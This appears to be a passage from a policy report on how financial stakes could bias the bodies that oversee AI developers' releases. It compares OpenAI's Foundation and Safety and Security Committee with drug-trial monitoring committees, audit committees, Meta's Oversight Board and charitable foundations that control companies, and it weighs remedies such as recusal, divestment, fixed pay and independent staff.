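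It is also hard to know whether replacing managers less often is good, since it could reflect patience or neglect. Sørensen blamed Novo Nordisk's board for reacting too slowly, but the Foundation had the votes to step in earlier and did not.

### What carries over to an AI developer

The most useful parallel between the Hershey trust and the OpenAI Foundation is that both have endowments much larger than their charitable work needs. Klick and Sitkoff argue that another $850 million would not have changed what the Hershey school could do day to day, so the trustees were under little pressure to get it. The school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963, although its endowment had grown. The OpenAI Foundation can similarly afford to give up money because its grants budget is small.

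Hershey's trustees gave up a large sum because their neighbors and an attorney general objected to the sale. This suggests a charity's directors may respond more to the people around them than to the value of the endowment. At OpenAI, those people include employees and investors who own stock, and they are more likely to object to a delayed release than to a hasty one.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware enforce OpenAI's safety commitments, and Fisher's record is a reason not to rely on them completely. His office first pressed the Trust to diversify and then fought the sale during an election campaign. How strictly an attorney general supervises OpenAI might depend on whether voters are more worried about AI or about losing a large employer.

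Both charities have replaced directors of the company they control when it was doing badly commercially. Hershey's trustees did so in 2007, after complaining that the share price had grown at half the rate of the S&P 500 since 2002. These cases show that a foundation can overrule a company's board, but not that it would do so to protect the public at the company's expense.

Neither company sells a product that could plausibly do harm far greater than the company's value. A drug with an undiscovered side effect could injure many people, but Novo Nordisk could pay substantial damages and would lose customers, so a foundation that cared only about the company's long-term value would still want it to be careful. Low debt and long survival suggest that a foundation looks after its company, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat the risk of an AI catastrophe, which falls mainly on other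 people.

Regulators must approve a drug before Novo Nordisk can sell it, so the Novo Nordisk Foundation, unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, does not have to be the last check on a dangerous product.

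## Committees that can overrule a company: clinical trials, audits and Meta's Oversight Board

An outside committee may advise a drug company to stop testing a drug on patients long before the drug reaches a regulator for approval. Drug companies usually choose and pay these committees. US companies also pay the directors who check their accounts, and Meta pays for a board that can overrule its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. All three arrangements limit how members can earn money from the company, because members may have to oppose it.

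### The committees that watch drug trials

In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug and who is getting the comparison treatment. This keeps their hopes from influencing the results, but it also means the people running the trial could miss a growing number of deaths among patients on the drug. A data monitoring committee, made up mostly of doctors with at least one statistician, looks at the results for each group during the trial and recommends continuing, changing or stopping it.

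The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, but it publishes recommendations for all such committees. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) advises that members have no ongoing financial relationship with the trial's sponsor, apart from their pay for serving on the committee. The latest version, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), extends this advice to financial relationships with the sponsor's direct competitors. A consultant to a competitor could gain if the trial failed, and so would have a financial reason to stop it too readily. In July 2026, the FDA still listed the 2024 text as a draft.

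The FDA also advises against appointing members with strong known views on the treatment, which it calls an intellectual conflict of interest. A strict application of that test to AI would keep many safety researchers off a developer's safety committee.

Committee members normally receive fees and travel costs. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model*, by Major‐Pedersen, McCullen and colleagues, describes a committee that four drug companies set up together to oversee drug safety studies. The committee's four members reported fees and travel reimbursement from all four companies. The company employees who co-wrote the paper reported owning stock in their employers.

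A flat fee does not make a committee fully independent. The FDA acknowledged in 2006 that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" because the sponsor generally picks the members, defines their task and pays them. A member who wants to serve on future committees has some reason to be easy to work with.

Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, discusses some critics' proposal that an independent public body choose the members, to reduce the sponsor's influence over who serves. Ellenberg doubts that one organization could find the right experts for every industry trial, and suggests that the FDA or a central ethics board could instead review the company's choices and reject people with conflicts. This is difficult because the researchers who know most about a disease have usually worked with the companies that make drugs for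 it.

### A trial stopped at Pfizer's expense

On December 2, 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib recommended stopping it. Half of the roughly 15,000 patients took torcetrapib with an older drug, atorvastatin, and half took atorvastatin alone. By then, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 taking only atorvastatin. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) put the final count at 93 deaths against 59.

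Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib and expected it to become one of its most important products. The company announced the end of the trial the same day and gave up on the drug. When the stock market next opened, Pfizer's shares fell by nearly 11%, which cut the company's value by about $21 billion. A committee member with $100,000 of Pfizer stock would have lost about $11,000 because of the recommendation. A charity that owned a quarter of Pfizer would have lost more than $5 billion.

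A committee can therefore cost the company that pays it an enormous amount of money. It is unclear whether rules about members' finances made a difference here, because 60% more deaths in one group would probably have alarmed a committee of stockholders too. A financial interest is more likely to matter when the numbers are small or conflicting.

The painkiller Vioxx is a more troubling case. Its maker withdrew it because it harmed the heart, and investigators later discovered that the chair of the monitoring committee for one important trial had significant financial ties to the company. Ellenberg writes that many people believed these ties might have led the chair, perhaps subconsciously, to judge the safety data less rigorously, but that nobody can prove whether they did. Nor can anyone prove whether financial interests influenced OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) when it considered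 delays but did not request them.

A government agency with no product to sell can also put pressure on a committee. Ellenberg describes how the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sometimes pressed the committee for its own trials of women's health treatments to make the recommendations the agency wanted. Agency staff saw the interim results and would not let the members discuss their recommendations in private. Outside experts may hesitate to resist because they depend on government research grants. The agency later changed its policy to allow private sessions.

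### Why companies follow advice they could reject

Pfizer was free to disagree with the committee because, according to the FDA, the sponsor makes the final decision to stop a trial. In *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025), Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues examined the written rules of 13 committees and found that all were advisory. OpenAI's SSC, which can halt a release, has much more formal power than any of them.

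But a company that ignored a warning about deaths would still be accountable to others. It must investigate the committee's safety findings and report serious ones to the FDA and to the doctors running the trial. The FDA can request the committee's records when the trial ends. The ethics boards that protect patients at each hospital can also act on the committee's recommendation. Continuing the trial despite the warning would also create evidence for future lawsuits against the company.

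The committee also sees results that the company does not. The FDA recommends that sponsors generally not see results by treatment group during a trial, and that a statistician with no other role in the trial prepare them for the committee. Managers therefore have less opportunity to present an unwelcome result in a reassuring way. At an AI developer, employees run the safety tests, see the results first and write the report that the overseers read.

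The FDA advises that a committee usually needs less proof to stop a trial early because the drug seems harmful than because it seems to work. A safety committee that applied the same rule to AI models would ask to delay a release when a test result was worrying but inconclusive.

Twelve of the 13 charters guarded against members' conflicts of interest, but only 10 gave the committee routine access to results that identified the treatment groups. One drug company's charter limited its committee to masked data and gave it no way to ask for more, so even disinterested members could have missed a dangerous drug.

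The charters also gave little guidance for cases where the company rejects the committee's recommendation. Only two dealt with disputes between the committee and the people running the trial. One provided for an outside arbitrator. The other let the members stop monitoring and disband, but forbade them to announce what they had recommended or what the sponsor had decided, so the public would not learn why they had quit.

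Eckstein and colleagues had only thirteen charters, too few to show what is typical, and had trouble getting those. They requested charters from 18 published Covid-19 trials and received four. Three others came from court records. OpenAI's unpublished contract with its Foundation about the SSC's powers is therefore less unusual than it might seem, though secrecy in medicine does little to justify secrecy in AI.

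### What audit committee members may earn

An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. They may have to tell the chief executive that last quarter's profit was smaller than the company wants to report, and disclosing the lower figure can immediately hurt the share price.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, gave the audit committees of listed US companies the authority to hire, pay and oversee their outside auditors. A committee can also hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the money the committee decides it needs for them.

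Every member of the audit committee must be independent. Under SEC Rule 10A-3, members may be paid for serving as directors but cannot accept any consulting or advisory fee from the company, however small. They also cannot be affiliates of the company, which broadly means people who control it or are controlled by it. The rule presumes that someone who owns 10% or less of the voting shares and is not an executive does not control the company.

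The rule does not restrict the form of a director's pay for board service, so a member can receive $300,000 of stock options for that work but would be disqualified by a $5,000 consulting contract. Congress was evidently more worried about favors from managers than about directors having a stake in the share price, which it may even have considered useful.

The rule also barely covers institutional stakes. Someone can serve on a company's audit committee while sitting on the board of an affiliate that owns much of the company, as long as they are otherwise independent and receive only ordinary director's pay. If OpenAI listed its shares, the Foundation's stake would not by itself keep the Foundation's outside directors off the company's audit committee.

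### Stock options and accounting restatements

Stock options give an audit committee member an especially strong reason to dislike bad news. Suppose a member has options to buy 10,000 shares at $50 each and the price is $60, so exercising them would yield a gain of $100,000. If correcting the accounts would lower the price to $48, an ordinary stockholder would lose 20%, but the member would lose the whole $100,000 because the options would no longer be worth exercising.

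*Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2008) examines whether audit committee members' pay is linked to restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. A restatement suggests that the original oversight failed. The study matched about 150 US companies that had restated their accounts with similar companies that had not. Companies that granted audit committee members more stock options were more likely to have restated.

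This fits the idea that options made members less willing to challenge the accounts, but other explanations are possible. Young, fast-growing companies often pay in options because they are short of cash, and they may also make more accounting mistakes because their finance departments have not kept up with their growth. Matching companies by traits such as size and industry reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A restatement also happens only if someone finds the error. A careless committee might leave bad accounts uncorrected for years, and its company would then be counted among those with accurate accounts.

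Companies may also pay their committees more because the work is harder. Engel, Hayes and Wang (2010) found in *Audit Committee Compensation and the Demand for Monitoring of the Financial Reporting Process* that pay was higher at companies whose accounts needed closer monitoring. If companies with difficult accounts pay more to attract good directors, a study could link high pay to accounting trouble even though the pay did no harm.

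An experiment can separate these explanations, because the researchers decide who gets which kind of pay. In *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?* (2009), Magilke, Mayhew and Pike had students play audit committee members in a simulated market. Those who received no stock-based pay were the most objective. Those whose pay was tied to the interests of current stockholders preferred aggressive reporting, which makes a company look better than it is. Those whose pay was tied to the interests of future stockholders, who gain if they can buy the shares cheaply, preferred reporting that was too pessimistic.

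This is the best evidence that stock pay can itself cause bias, although students in a laboratory have no professional reputation to protect and face no risk of a lawsuit. The third group's behavior also suggests that a stake does not always bias its holder toward good news, because the effect depends on when and how the holder gets paid.

Some evidence favors letting directors own shares. Beasley (1996) compared 75 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 75 that had not, and found that fraud was less likely where outside directors owned more of the company. Directors with large holdings of ordinary stock lose heavily when a fraud comes to light, so they have a reason to prevent one. This finding is also only a correlation, and it covers all outside directors, not just those on audit committees.

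Carcello and Neal (2003) studied a situation closer to a safety warning, in which a company's auditor had just expressed doubt that the company would survive. Companies were more likely to dismiss the auditor afterward if audit committee members owned more stock. The two findings may be compatible. Owners of ordinary stock have good reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but less reason to welcome a public warning that it might happen.

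At an AI developer, that would mean a director who owns stock might support careful testing and still resent the tester who recommends a delay. But these studies, like the research on bank executives, all concern personal gains, not stock held by a charity.

### How Meta pays for its Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board so that people outside the company could review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It pays for the board through a Delaware purpose trust, the same kind of trust as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022.

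Under the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2025), Meta transfers money to a professional trust company, which holds and invests it. Up to six individual trustees decide how much to pass on to a separate company that runs the board and contracts with its members. Meta must agree to the trust's yearly investment plan but does not have to approve ordinary payments for the board's work.

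Each individual trustee earns $200,000 a year and the chair earns $220,000, both adjusted for inflation. Neither amount depends on Meta's profits or share price. The trust also pays the board members who decide cases, so their pay does not come directly from Meta. The trustees must consent before a member's contract is ended, and the board's charter forbids them to remove a member because of a decision about a post.

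The trust that funds the Oversight Board is irrevocable, and Meta gave up its interest in the money it paid in, so it cannot simply take the money back. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfill its purpose, the remaining money goes to organizations that protect free expression.

Meta can take assets out of the Oversight Board's trust if it replaces them with others of equal value and gives 30 days' notice. The clause exists to make Meta the owner of the assets for income tax purposes. The trustees check that the values are equal, but the agreement gives them no other ground for refusing. The clause does not exclude Meta's own stock, and the trust company needs Meta's consent to sell the trust's property. In principle, Meta could therefore replace the trust's cash with Meta shares and give its overseers an institutional stake in the company. There is no sign that it has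 done so.

### What happens when the money runs out

Meta's promise covers only the money it has already given the trust. If the trust runs short, the only further payment Meta must make is for the insurance of the people who manage the board. The trustees can recommend more funding, but the agreement lets Meta accept or reject this "in its sole and absolute discretion".

As an invented example, suppose the trust has $90 million and the board costs $30 million a year. In the first year, Meta could do little to punish an unwelcome decision. By the third year, a refusal to add money would close the board within months, and its members would know that. Their pay would still be fixed, but its continuation would depend on Meta.

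Meta also has considerable influence over who the trustees are. It fills vacancies and chooses the chair. Trustees serve a first term of two years and later terms of three years. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and during an early period of each term after the first. A December 2025 amendment appears to have lengthened that early period from six months to twelve, which would let Meta dismiss a trustee during half of each three-year term.

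The trustees and Meta can change the agreement together if the trustees think the change would serve the trust's purpose. Under the version in the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), they also needed the trust company's consent. They now need it only for changes that would give the trust company more work. The trust company may never have planned to object, but it was the only party to the agreement whose place did not depend on Meta alone.

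The board's power over Meta is narrow. Meta says in the agreement that it intends to follow the board's decisions about individual posts, but the board's opinions on Meta's general policies are only advice. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board criticized the company that April for making the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them.

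### Pay, information and the power to say no

| | Trial monitoring committee | Audit committee | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' pay | Fees from the sponsor, with no other ongoing financial ties recommended | Directors' pay, which may include stock and options | Cash from a trust that Meta funds |
| Information | Usually results that the sponsor cannot see | Reports from managers and the auditor, plus its own advisers | Mostly Meta's own account of each case, plus public comments |
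| Power over the company | Advice, backed by safety-reporting laws | Hires and replaces the auditor | Decisions on single posts, which Meta has said it will follow |

The trial committee has the least formal power of the three, yet its advice cost Pfizer $21 billion in a day. The committee had evidence that Pfizer had not seen and could not safely ignore, and a regulator would have learned of any attempt to continue the trial.

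The Oversight Board's funding has the most elaborate protection, but the board decides only small matters. A wrong decision about one post does Meta almost no harm, so the board's record is weak evidence of how Meta would respond if the same people could hold back a major product. Meta might be less willing to renew funding for a board with that power.

OpenAI's SSC has more formal power than any of the three, but it relies on OpenAI for most of its information about a model. It also cannot count on a regulator to notice if the company withholds a bad test result.

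## What the cases share, and designs proposed to limit the distortion

The OpenAI Foundation can halt a release, but it may lose money by doing so. Other overseers either have power but no financial stake, or have very little power and very little stake.

| Overseer | Who holds the stake | Who can stop the company | Same people? | Members' pay | Known interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2019–2023 | Investors, employees and, for a small capped part, the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Only a minority of directors could have stakes | Outside directors had no equity | Dismissed the chief executive, who returned within days |
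| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, investors and employees | Its Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Apparently undisclosed | Two formal requests to delay models |
| Anthropic's trust | Founders, employees, investors and a company-owned fund | The directors, most of whom the trust elects | Not the trustees, but two directors are founders | No stock for trustees | None publicly known |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | The foundation and other investors | The foundation's directors, through its votes | Yes | A reasonable annual fee | Replaced seven of the company's 12 directors |
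| Hershey's trust | The trust and other investors | The trustees, through its votes | Yes | Fees | Called off the company's sale under public pressure |
| Pfizer's trial committee | Pfizer's stockholders | Pfizer, on the committee's advice | No | Fees from the company | Ended a large drug trial |
| Audit committees | Stockholders, often including members | The committee, on accounting matters | Often | Cash, stock or options | Vary by company |
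| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta's stockholders | The board, on single posts | No | Cash from a trust | Overruled Meta on individual posts |

### Money and control, together or apart

The OpenAI Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Hershey trust each hold a large stake in a company and control it. Their wealth makes them less dependent on the company for funds, but they share the financial loss when they act against its commercial interests. Anthropic's trustees, drug-trial committees and Meta's Oversight Board don't share such losses, but they depend on people who do. Anthropic's founders and employees can apparently overrule the trustees, drug companies usually choose and pay the trial committees, and Meta decides whether to renew its board's funding.

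The most expensive safety intervention in the table came from Pfizer's trial committee, which could only give advice. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to seek better commercial results. The trial committee also had better information and a regulator behind it, so this contrast may not show that separating money from control makes an overseer more careful. The table's last column also covers only what became public.

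Ideally, an overseer would have its own money, whose value did not depend on the company's share price. Some proposed designs are meant to achieve this. Others leave the overseer's financial stake in place but are meant to keep it from affecting decisions.

### No stake for the people who decide

The simplest rule bars anyone who votes on a release from holding the developer's stock or receiving pay tied to its performance. Anthropic applies a version of this rule to its trustees, and the FDA recommends a similar one for clinical trial committees. The rule removes the most direct personal stakes and costs little, although a developer may have to pay more cash to attract good people. It also excludes former employees who have kept their shares, including some of the people who know the company's models best.

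A rule that covers only the developer's own stock is too narrow, because it leaves out stakes in companies that do business with the developer. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras, and D'Angelo was one of the first members of the Safety and Security Committee. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are together worth more than $2 billion, including roughly $1.7 billion in Helion Energy.

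The rule could also cover suppliers, major customers and competitors, with an exception for small holdings through diversified funds. But a ban that broad would exclude many people who understand the industry. It also would not remove the institutional stake, because a Foundation director who owned no shares would still be partly responsible for the Foundation's $200 billion.

### Votes only by members without a stake

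OpenAI's 2019 rule let some directors hold a stake but barred them from voting when it might conflict with the mission. Such a rule keeps their knowledge available and can work on a committee where few members have conflicts. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025) lists the SSC's members in November 2025 as Zico Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano has since joined. If D'Angelo sat out a decision about a model that Quora was waiting to sell, the other four could still decide. On the company's board, where critics count six directors with commercial ties, the same rule could leave three people voting.

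Recusal also wastes expertise. Christiano advises a US government center that tests AI models, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the center loses an experienced evaluator's help in testing every developer's models.

The rule cannot deal with an institutional stake, because all the Foundation's directors share it. If that stake disqualified a director from voting on a release, no one on the SSC could vote.

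### A separate holder for the charity's stock

Another option is to move the financial stake to a second charity, which would take over the Foundation's ordinary stock, warrant and grants. The Foundation would keep its Class N stock and the SSC. Anthropic's structure is the nearest existing model, since its trust elects directors while a separate fund holds shares for public benefit.

OpenAI proposed a different separation in December 2024. Its nonprofit would have kept a stake in the company and made grants for health care, education and science, but it would have lost control of the company. The stake would no longer have created a conflict of interest in oversight, because the nonprofit would no longer have been the overseer. Not For Private Gain objected that profit would no longer have been subordinate to the mission.

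Transferring the Foundation's ordinary shares would be less disruptive than transferring control, because the Foundation would keep its Class N stock. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires notice before a change of control but does not list a transfer of ordinary shares. Charity law would probably still give the attorney general some say in a gift that large. The Foundation would still need money. A $2 billion endowment in government bonds yielding 4% would provide $80 million a year and use only 1% of the Foundation's present stake.

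Little would change if the Foundation gave its shares to a new charity with the same directors. With different directors, the new charity could become a powerful stockholder with no responsibility for safety. OpenAI Group's stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, and a charity that wanted faster growth might join Microsoft and other investors to do that. Making the charity's shares nonvoting would prevent it from joining them, but the remaining investors could then reach two-thirds more easily. A better design would let the Foundation keep the right to vote the shares after giving them away. Dario Amodei has a similar arrangement with two charity funds that hold Anthropic stock.

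### Cash, or a planned sale

OpenAI could not afford to pay the Foundation in cash in 2025, but the Foundation would get cash and reduce its stake by selling its stock gradually. There is precedent for official support of such diversification. Pennsylvania's attorney general reportedly urged Hershey's trustees to diversify, but later opposed the way they tried to do it.

As an example, suppose a charity has $100 billion of stock and sells 10% of its remaining shares at the end of each year. If the price stays constant, its holding after *n* years is:

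**Stock remaining = $100 billion × 0.9ⁿ**

| Years of selling | Stock remaining | Cash raised | Loss if the price falls 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | nothing | $2.0 billion |
| 1 | $90 billion | $10 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 3 | $73 billion | $27 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 5 | $59 billion | $41 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10 | $35 billion | $65 billion | $0.7 billion |

After ten years, a delay that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the charity about a third as much as at the start. The charity would also have $65 billion that did not depend on the developer, assuming it had not spent the money on grants.

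But the charity would miss much of the gain if the company did extremely well. The next table compares this charity with one that never sells, leaving out any interest or grants.

| Share price over the ten years | Never sells | Sells 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Rises steadily to ten times its starting level | $1,000 billion | $584 billion |
| Stays the same, then jumps tenfold after the last sale | $1,000 billion | $414 billion |
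| Stays the same, then falls to zero after the last sale | nothing | $65 billion |

In the two tenfold cases, the charity gives up between $416 billion and $586 billion, several times what it started with. This is a serious objection for the OpenAI Foundation, because its predecessor had a claim on the surplus so that the public would benefit if OpenAI became enormously profitable. But the charity would still have at least $414 billion, over 400 times what the Foundation pledged to give away in its first year of large grants, and another $400 billion would probably do less good than the first.

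Ten years may also be too slow. The charity still has 90% of its stock after the first year, which is little progress if AGI is as close as Altman expects. Selling 30% a year would reduce the holding to about $34 billion in three years. But at that rate the OpenAI Foundation would have to sell roughly $60 billion of stock in the first year, about half of what OpenAI raised in its largest funding round, and would be competing with OpenAI for investors' money.

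Selling also gives a charity a new reason to care about short-term prices. If it sold $10 billion of stock on one day each year, a 2% fall just before the sale would cost it $200 million that it could never recover. If it sold the same amount in 12 equal monthly sales, a 2% fall before any one of them would cost it about $17 million. The charity should fix the schedule in advance, because SSC members may know about a bad test result before investors do. If they could choose when to sell, they might profit from that knowledge or appear to.

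If the charity invested the proceeds in a fund that tracks the stock market, part of the money would go back into Microsoft and other companies that gain from AI, though the charity would also have a reason to care about damage to the rest of the economy. Government bonds would separate its finances from those of AI companies more completely.

If the Foundation sold ordinary stock, other stockholders could more easily remove the directors it appoints. If each share had one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders would need 90% of their own votes to reach the required two-thirds. If the Foundation had cut its stake to about 9%, they would need 73%. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive a stock market listing. The Foundation should probably get that confirmation before it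 sells much of its stock.

### Capping or replacing the warrant

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the terms of the Foundation's warrant. Publishing them would let outsiders measure the incentive the warrant creates, but reducing that incentive would require changing the warrant.

One possible change is to cap what the warrant pays. In the earlier example with a warrant on 20 shares, the risky plan was worth an average of $520 to the Foundation and the steady plan $500. If the warrant stopped gaining value once the share price reached $15, the risky plan's average would fall to $500 and the Foundation would no longer have a reason to prefer it. A warrant on 40 shares would need to be capped at a lower share price, $12.50, so OpenAI would have to consider the warrant's size when setting the cap.

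A cap would take money from the charity in the outcomes where OpenAI became most valuable. Replacing the warrant with ordinary stock of equal value would avoid an immediate loss and reduce both the reward for long shots and the exposure to everyday price changes. At the end of 2025, a 2% fall in price would have cost the Foundation about $0.5 billion on $26.8 billion of ordinary stock, compared with an estimated $0.7 billion to $1 billion on the warrant.

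Other stockholders might resist, because the warrant dilutes them only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, while new stock would dilute them immediately. The two sides would also have to agree on what the warrant was worth.

### Fixed, deferred or debt-like pay

A fixed cash fee is the easiest way to pay overseers without giving them a stake, and Magilke, Mayhew and Pike's experiment with students supports it. The fee does not remove overseers' wish to be reappointed. A single long term would help with that, but would also make a poor appointment harder to correct.

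Deferred pay holds back part of a fee for several years, and a clawback lets the payer recover money already paid. After the 2008 financial crisis, European regulators began requiring banks to defer part of senior staff's bonuses. At an AI developer, a committee member might wait five years for half of a $300,000 fee and lose that half if an investigation found that the member had ignored a serious warning. This gives the member a reason to care about harm that appears only after a release. If the deferred half is in the developer's stock, however, the member keeps a financial stake in the developer for longer.

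Some banking scholars proposed paying executives partly in debt, a fixed sum the company owes them. The holder gains nothing if the share price doubles but may lose everything if the company fails. Such debt suits a safety overseer better than stock options, which do the reverse.

None of these arrangements gives members much more reason to prevent a catastrophe, since a member can lose no more than the fee. A clawback might also make members too cautious, since an investigation is more likely to blame them for a harmful release than for an unnecessary delay. Pay rules also can't offset gains or losses in the value of the charity's own stock.

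### Separate directors, staff and lawyers

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of OpenAI's critics, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Adding directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would weaken its ties to company business, although these directors would still share responsibility for the Foundation's stock. OpenAI prefers shared directors to avoid fragmenting its governance, but Foundation-only directors could attend the company's meetings without voting, as Kolter does.

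Permanent staff may matter more. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain, told 80,000 Hours that leaving the work to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". Whitmer also doubted that they would have the nerve to block a product worth billions of dollars. Permanent staff could give directors the technical evidence to defend an unpopular decision, but the directors would still need the nerve to make it.

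The committee currently gets much of its information from the company, which can reorganize the teams that produce it. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, including its Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face attack. The Foundation has a contractual right to borrow the company's employees, but many of them have OpenAI stock. The Foundation would do better to hire its own people and pay them in cash. Fifty specialists at an average of $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 0.025% of the Foundation's stake.

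Not For Private Gain also calls for an independent chief executive for the Foundation and asks whether its board has its own lawyers. Separate advice is feasible, because the attorneys general hired independent financial advisers to check the terms of the restructuring. A lawyer who worked only for the Foundation could tell its directors, for instance, whether they may count lost grants as harm to the mission. The company has an interest in the answer, so its lawyer would not be independent.

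A new staff could still become dependent on the company. Its members might hope to work there later, and they would need the company's cooperation to test unreleased models. The Foundation could reduce the influence of future jobs by requiring a waiting period before staff joined the company, but this would make it harder to recruit people whom AI developers also want to hire.

### Paying for a pause

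A committee may hesitate to delay a model if doing so would leave the company short of cash. Rohan Sharma, a technical expert on AI standards, proposes that boards have the finance chief project the effects of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The projection would show which computing bills would continue, what the company would owe customers, and how the delay would affect cash and executives' pay. Sharma calls 90 days a stress test, not a standard for every case.

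OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $50 billion, or roughly $12 billion per 90 days. If delaying a model reduced that by a tenth, a reserve of $1.2 billion would cover the lost revenue. Anthropic's contractual commitments for the year after September 2026 are about $17 billion per 90 days, if they fall due evenly. The money from its listing would cover that amount several times over, even if a delay stopped all its revenue.

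The reserve would have to be money that managers could not spend on anything else. Otherwise a company in difficulty would use it up first, and none would be left when the board needed to hold back a model. However, a developer with a reserve would have less to spend on computing power than a competitor without one.

A reserve would cover bills but would not compensate stockholders, including the Foundation, for a lower share price. It helps most with fear of a financial crisis, which can affect even an overseer who owns no stock, and does little to reduce the wish for a higher valuation.

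Sharma also wants companies to decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it. Anyone who authorizes an override would have to record the reasons before the release, and managers who bypassed the rules would face consequences. These measures would make it harder to give in to commercial pressure unnoticed, but a committee could still decide that the evidence was good enough and never call for a pause.

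### Disclosure that someone can enforce

Outsiders can check little of OpenAI's compliance with its commitments. In its September 2026 review of 20 commitments, Not For Private Gain rated only five as compliant. It had to presume compliance on another eight, mostly because OpenAI had published too little to confirm it.

Christiano said on joining the SSC that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A public record of the committee's decisions would be a reasonable start. It could list each model's test results, the safeguards the committee required, any delay, and which members had financial interests in the outcome. After several years, researchers could use the record to check whether the committee was more lenient with expensive models.

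The attorneys general could ask for some of this now. Under the California memorandum, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives four times a year. It does not require anyone from the SSC to attend. The office could therefore hear regularly from people who want to release models but seldom from the SSC, which can stop a release. Adding Kolter to the meetings would take very little effort.

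Disclosure also allows others to act. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that stockholders could sue if OpenAI ignored safety for profit, and that its charter makes such a case more likely to succeed. A stock market listing would let much smaller stockholders sue. Few stockholders will want to sue over a release that made them money, but some investors buy small holdings to challenge companies.

However, if every formal request for a delay became public as soon as it was made, each could move the share price, and managers would have a stronger reason to talk the committee out of making one. Members might rely more on informal questions that left no record. The company could instead give the attorneys general a full account immediately and publish a summary some months later, which would also protect details that could help an attacker.

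### A safety committee required by law

All the designs so far depend on a developer adopting them or an attorney general bargaining for them. Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee of three independent directors who are experts in AI safety. The committee would track the risks, recommend a compliance framework to the full board and require regular safety audits. The proposal is modeled on the audit committee that listed companies must have.

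Fan and Nguyen argue that the nonprofit board above OpenAI's company did not work, citing the departure of safety researchers. The committee they propose would make safety part of an ordinary board's job. They admit that it would take money startups need to build models, but consider the burden acceptable given the danger. A committee of three informed directors would be a clear improvement for a developer with no outside safety body.

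The proposal does less about financial interests. Audit committee rules let members own stock and receive options, so a law that copied them would leave personal stakes in place. The committee would mainly review and recommend, whereas OpenAI's SSC can already halt a release. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association publish a list of candidates. The association's members invest in startups, so the list might favor people investors are comfortable with.

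State law also has limited reach. A company can incorporate in a state without the requirement, and a law that covers only startups would miss established companies such as Google and Meta. A legislature could strengthen the proposal by covering every developer that sells the most capable models to its residents, giving the committee power to delay a release, and barring its members from owning stock in the developer. These conditions would make the committee's three seats harder to fill, especially if several companies had to fill them at once.

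### Existing laws and overseers' finances

California and the European Union already regulate how developers manage severe risks. Not For Private Gain explains that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, and with the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks its framework.

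That lets companies make financial rules for overseers enforceable. If OpenAI's framework barred anyone with a personal stake from voting on a release, a breach could lead to a penalty. But Not For Private Gain finds OpenAI's current framework weaker than its older Preparedness Framework, which assigns specific safety judgments to an internal advisory group and also covers models used only inside the company.

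The EU code comes closer to addressing money. In its safety chapter, the signs of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for the staff who assess risks. This guidance covers staff and doesn't limit what a director or a controlling charity may own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Neither measure would limit overseers' financial interests, though an auditor could examine them if the law provided for it.

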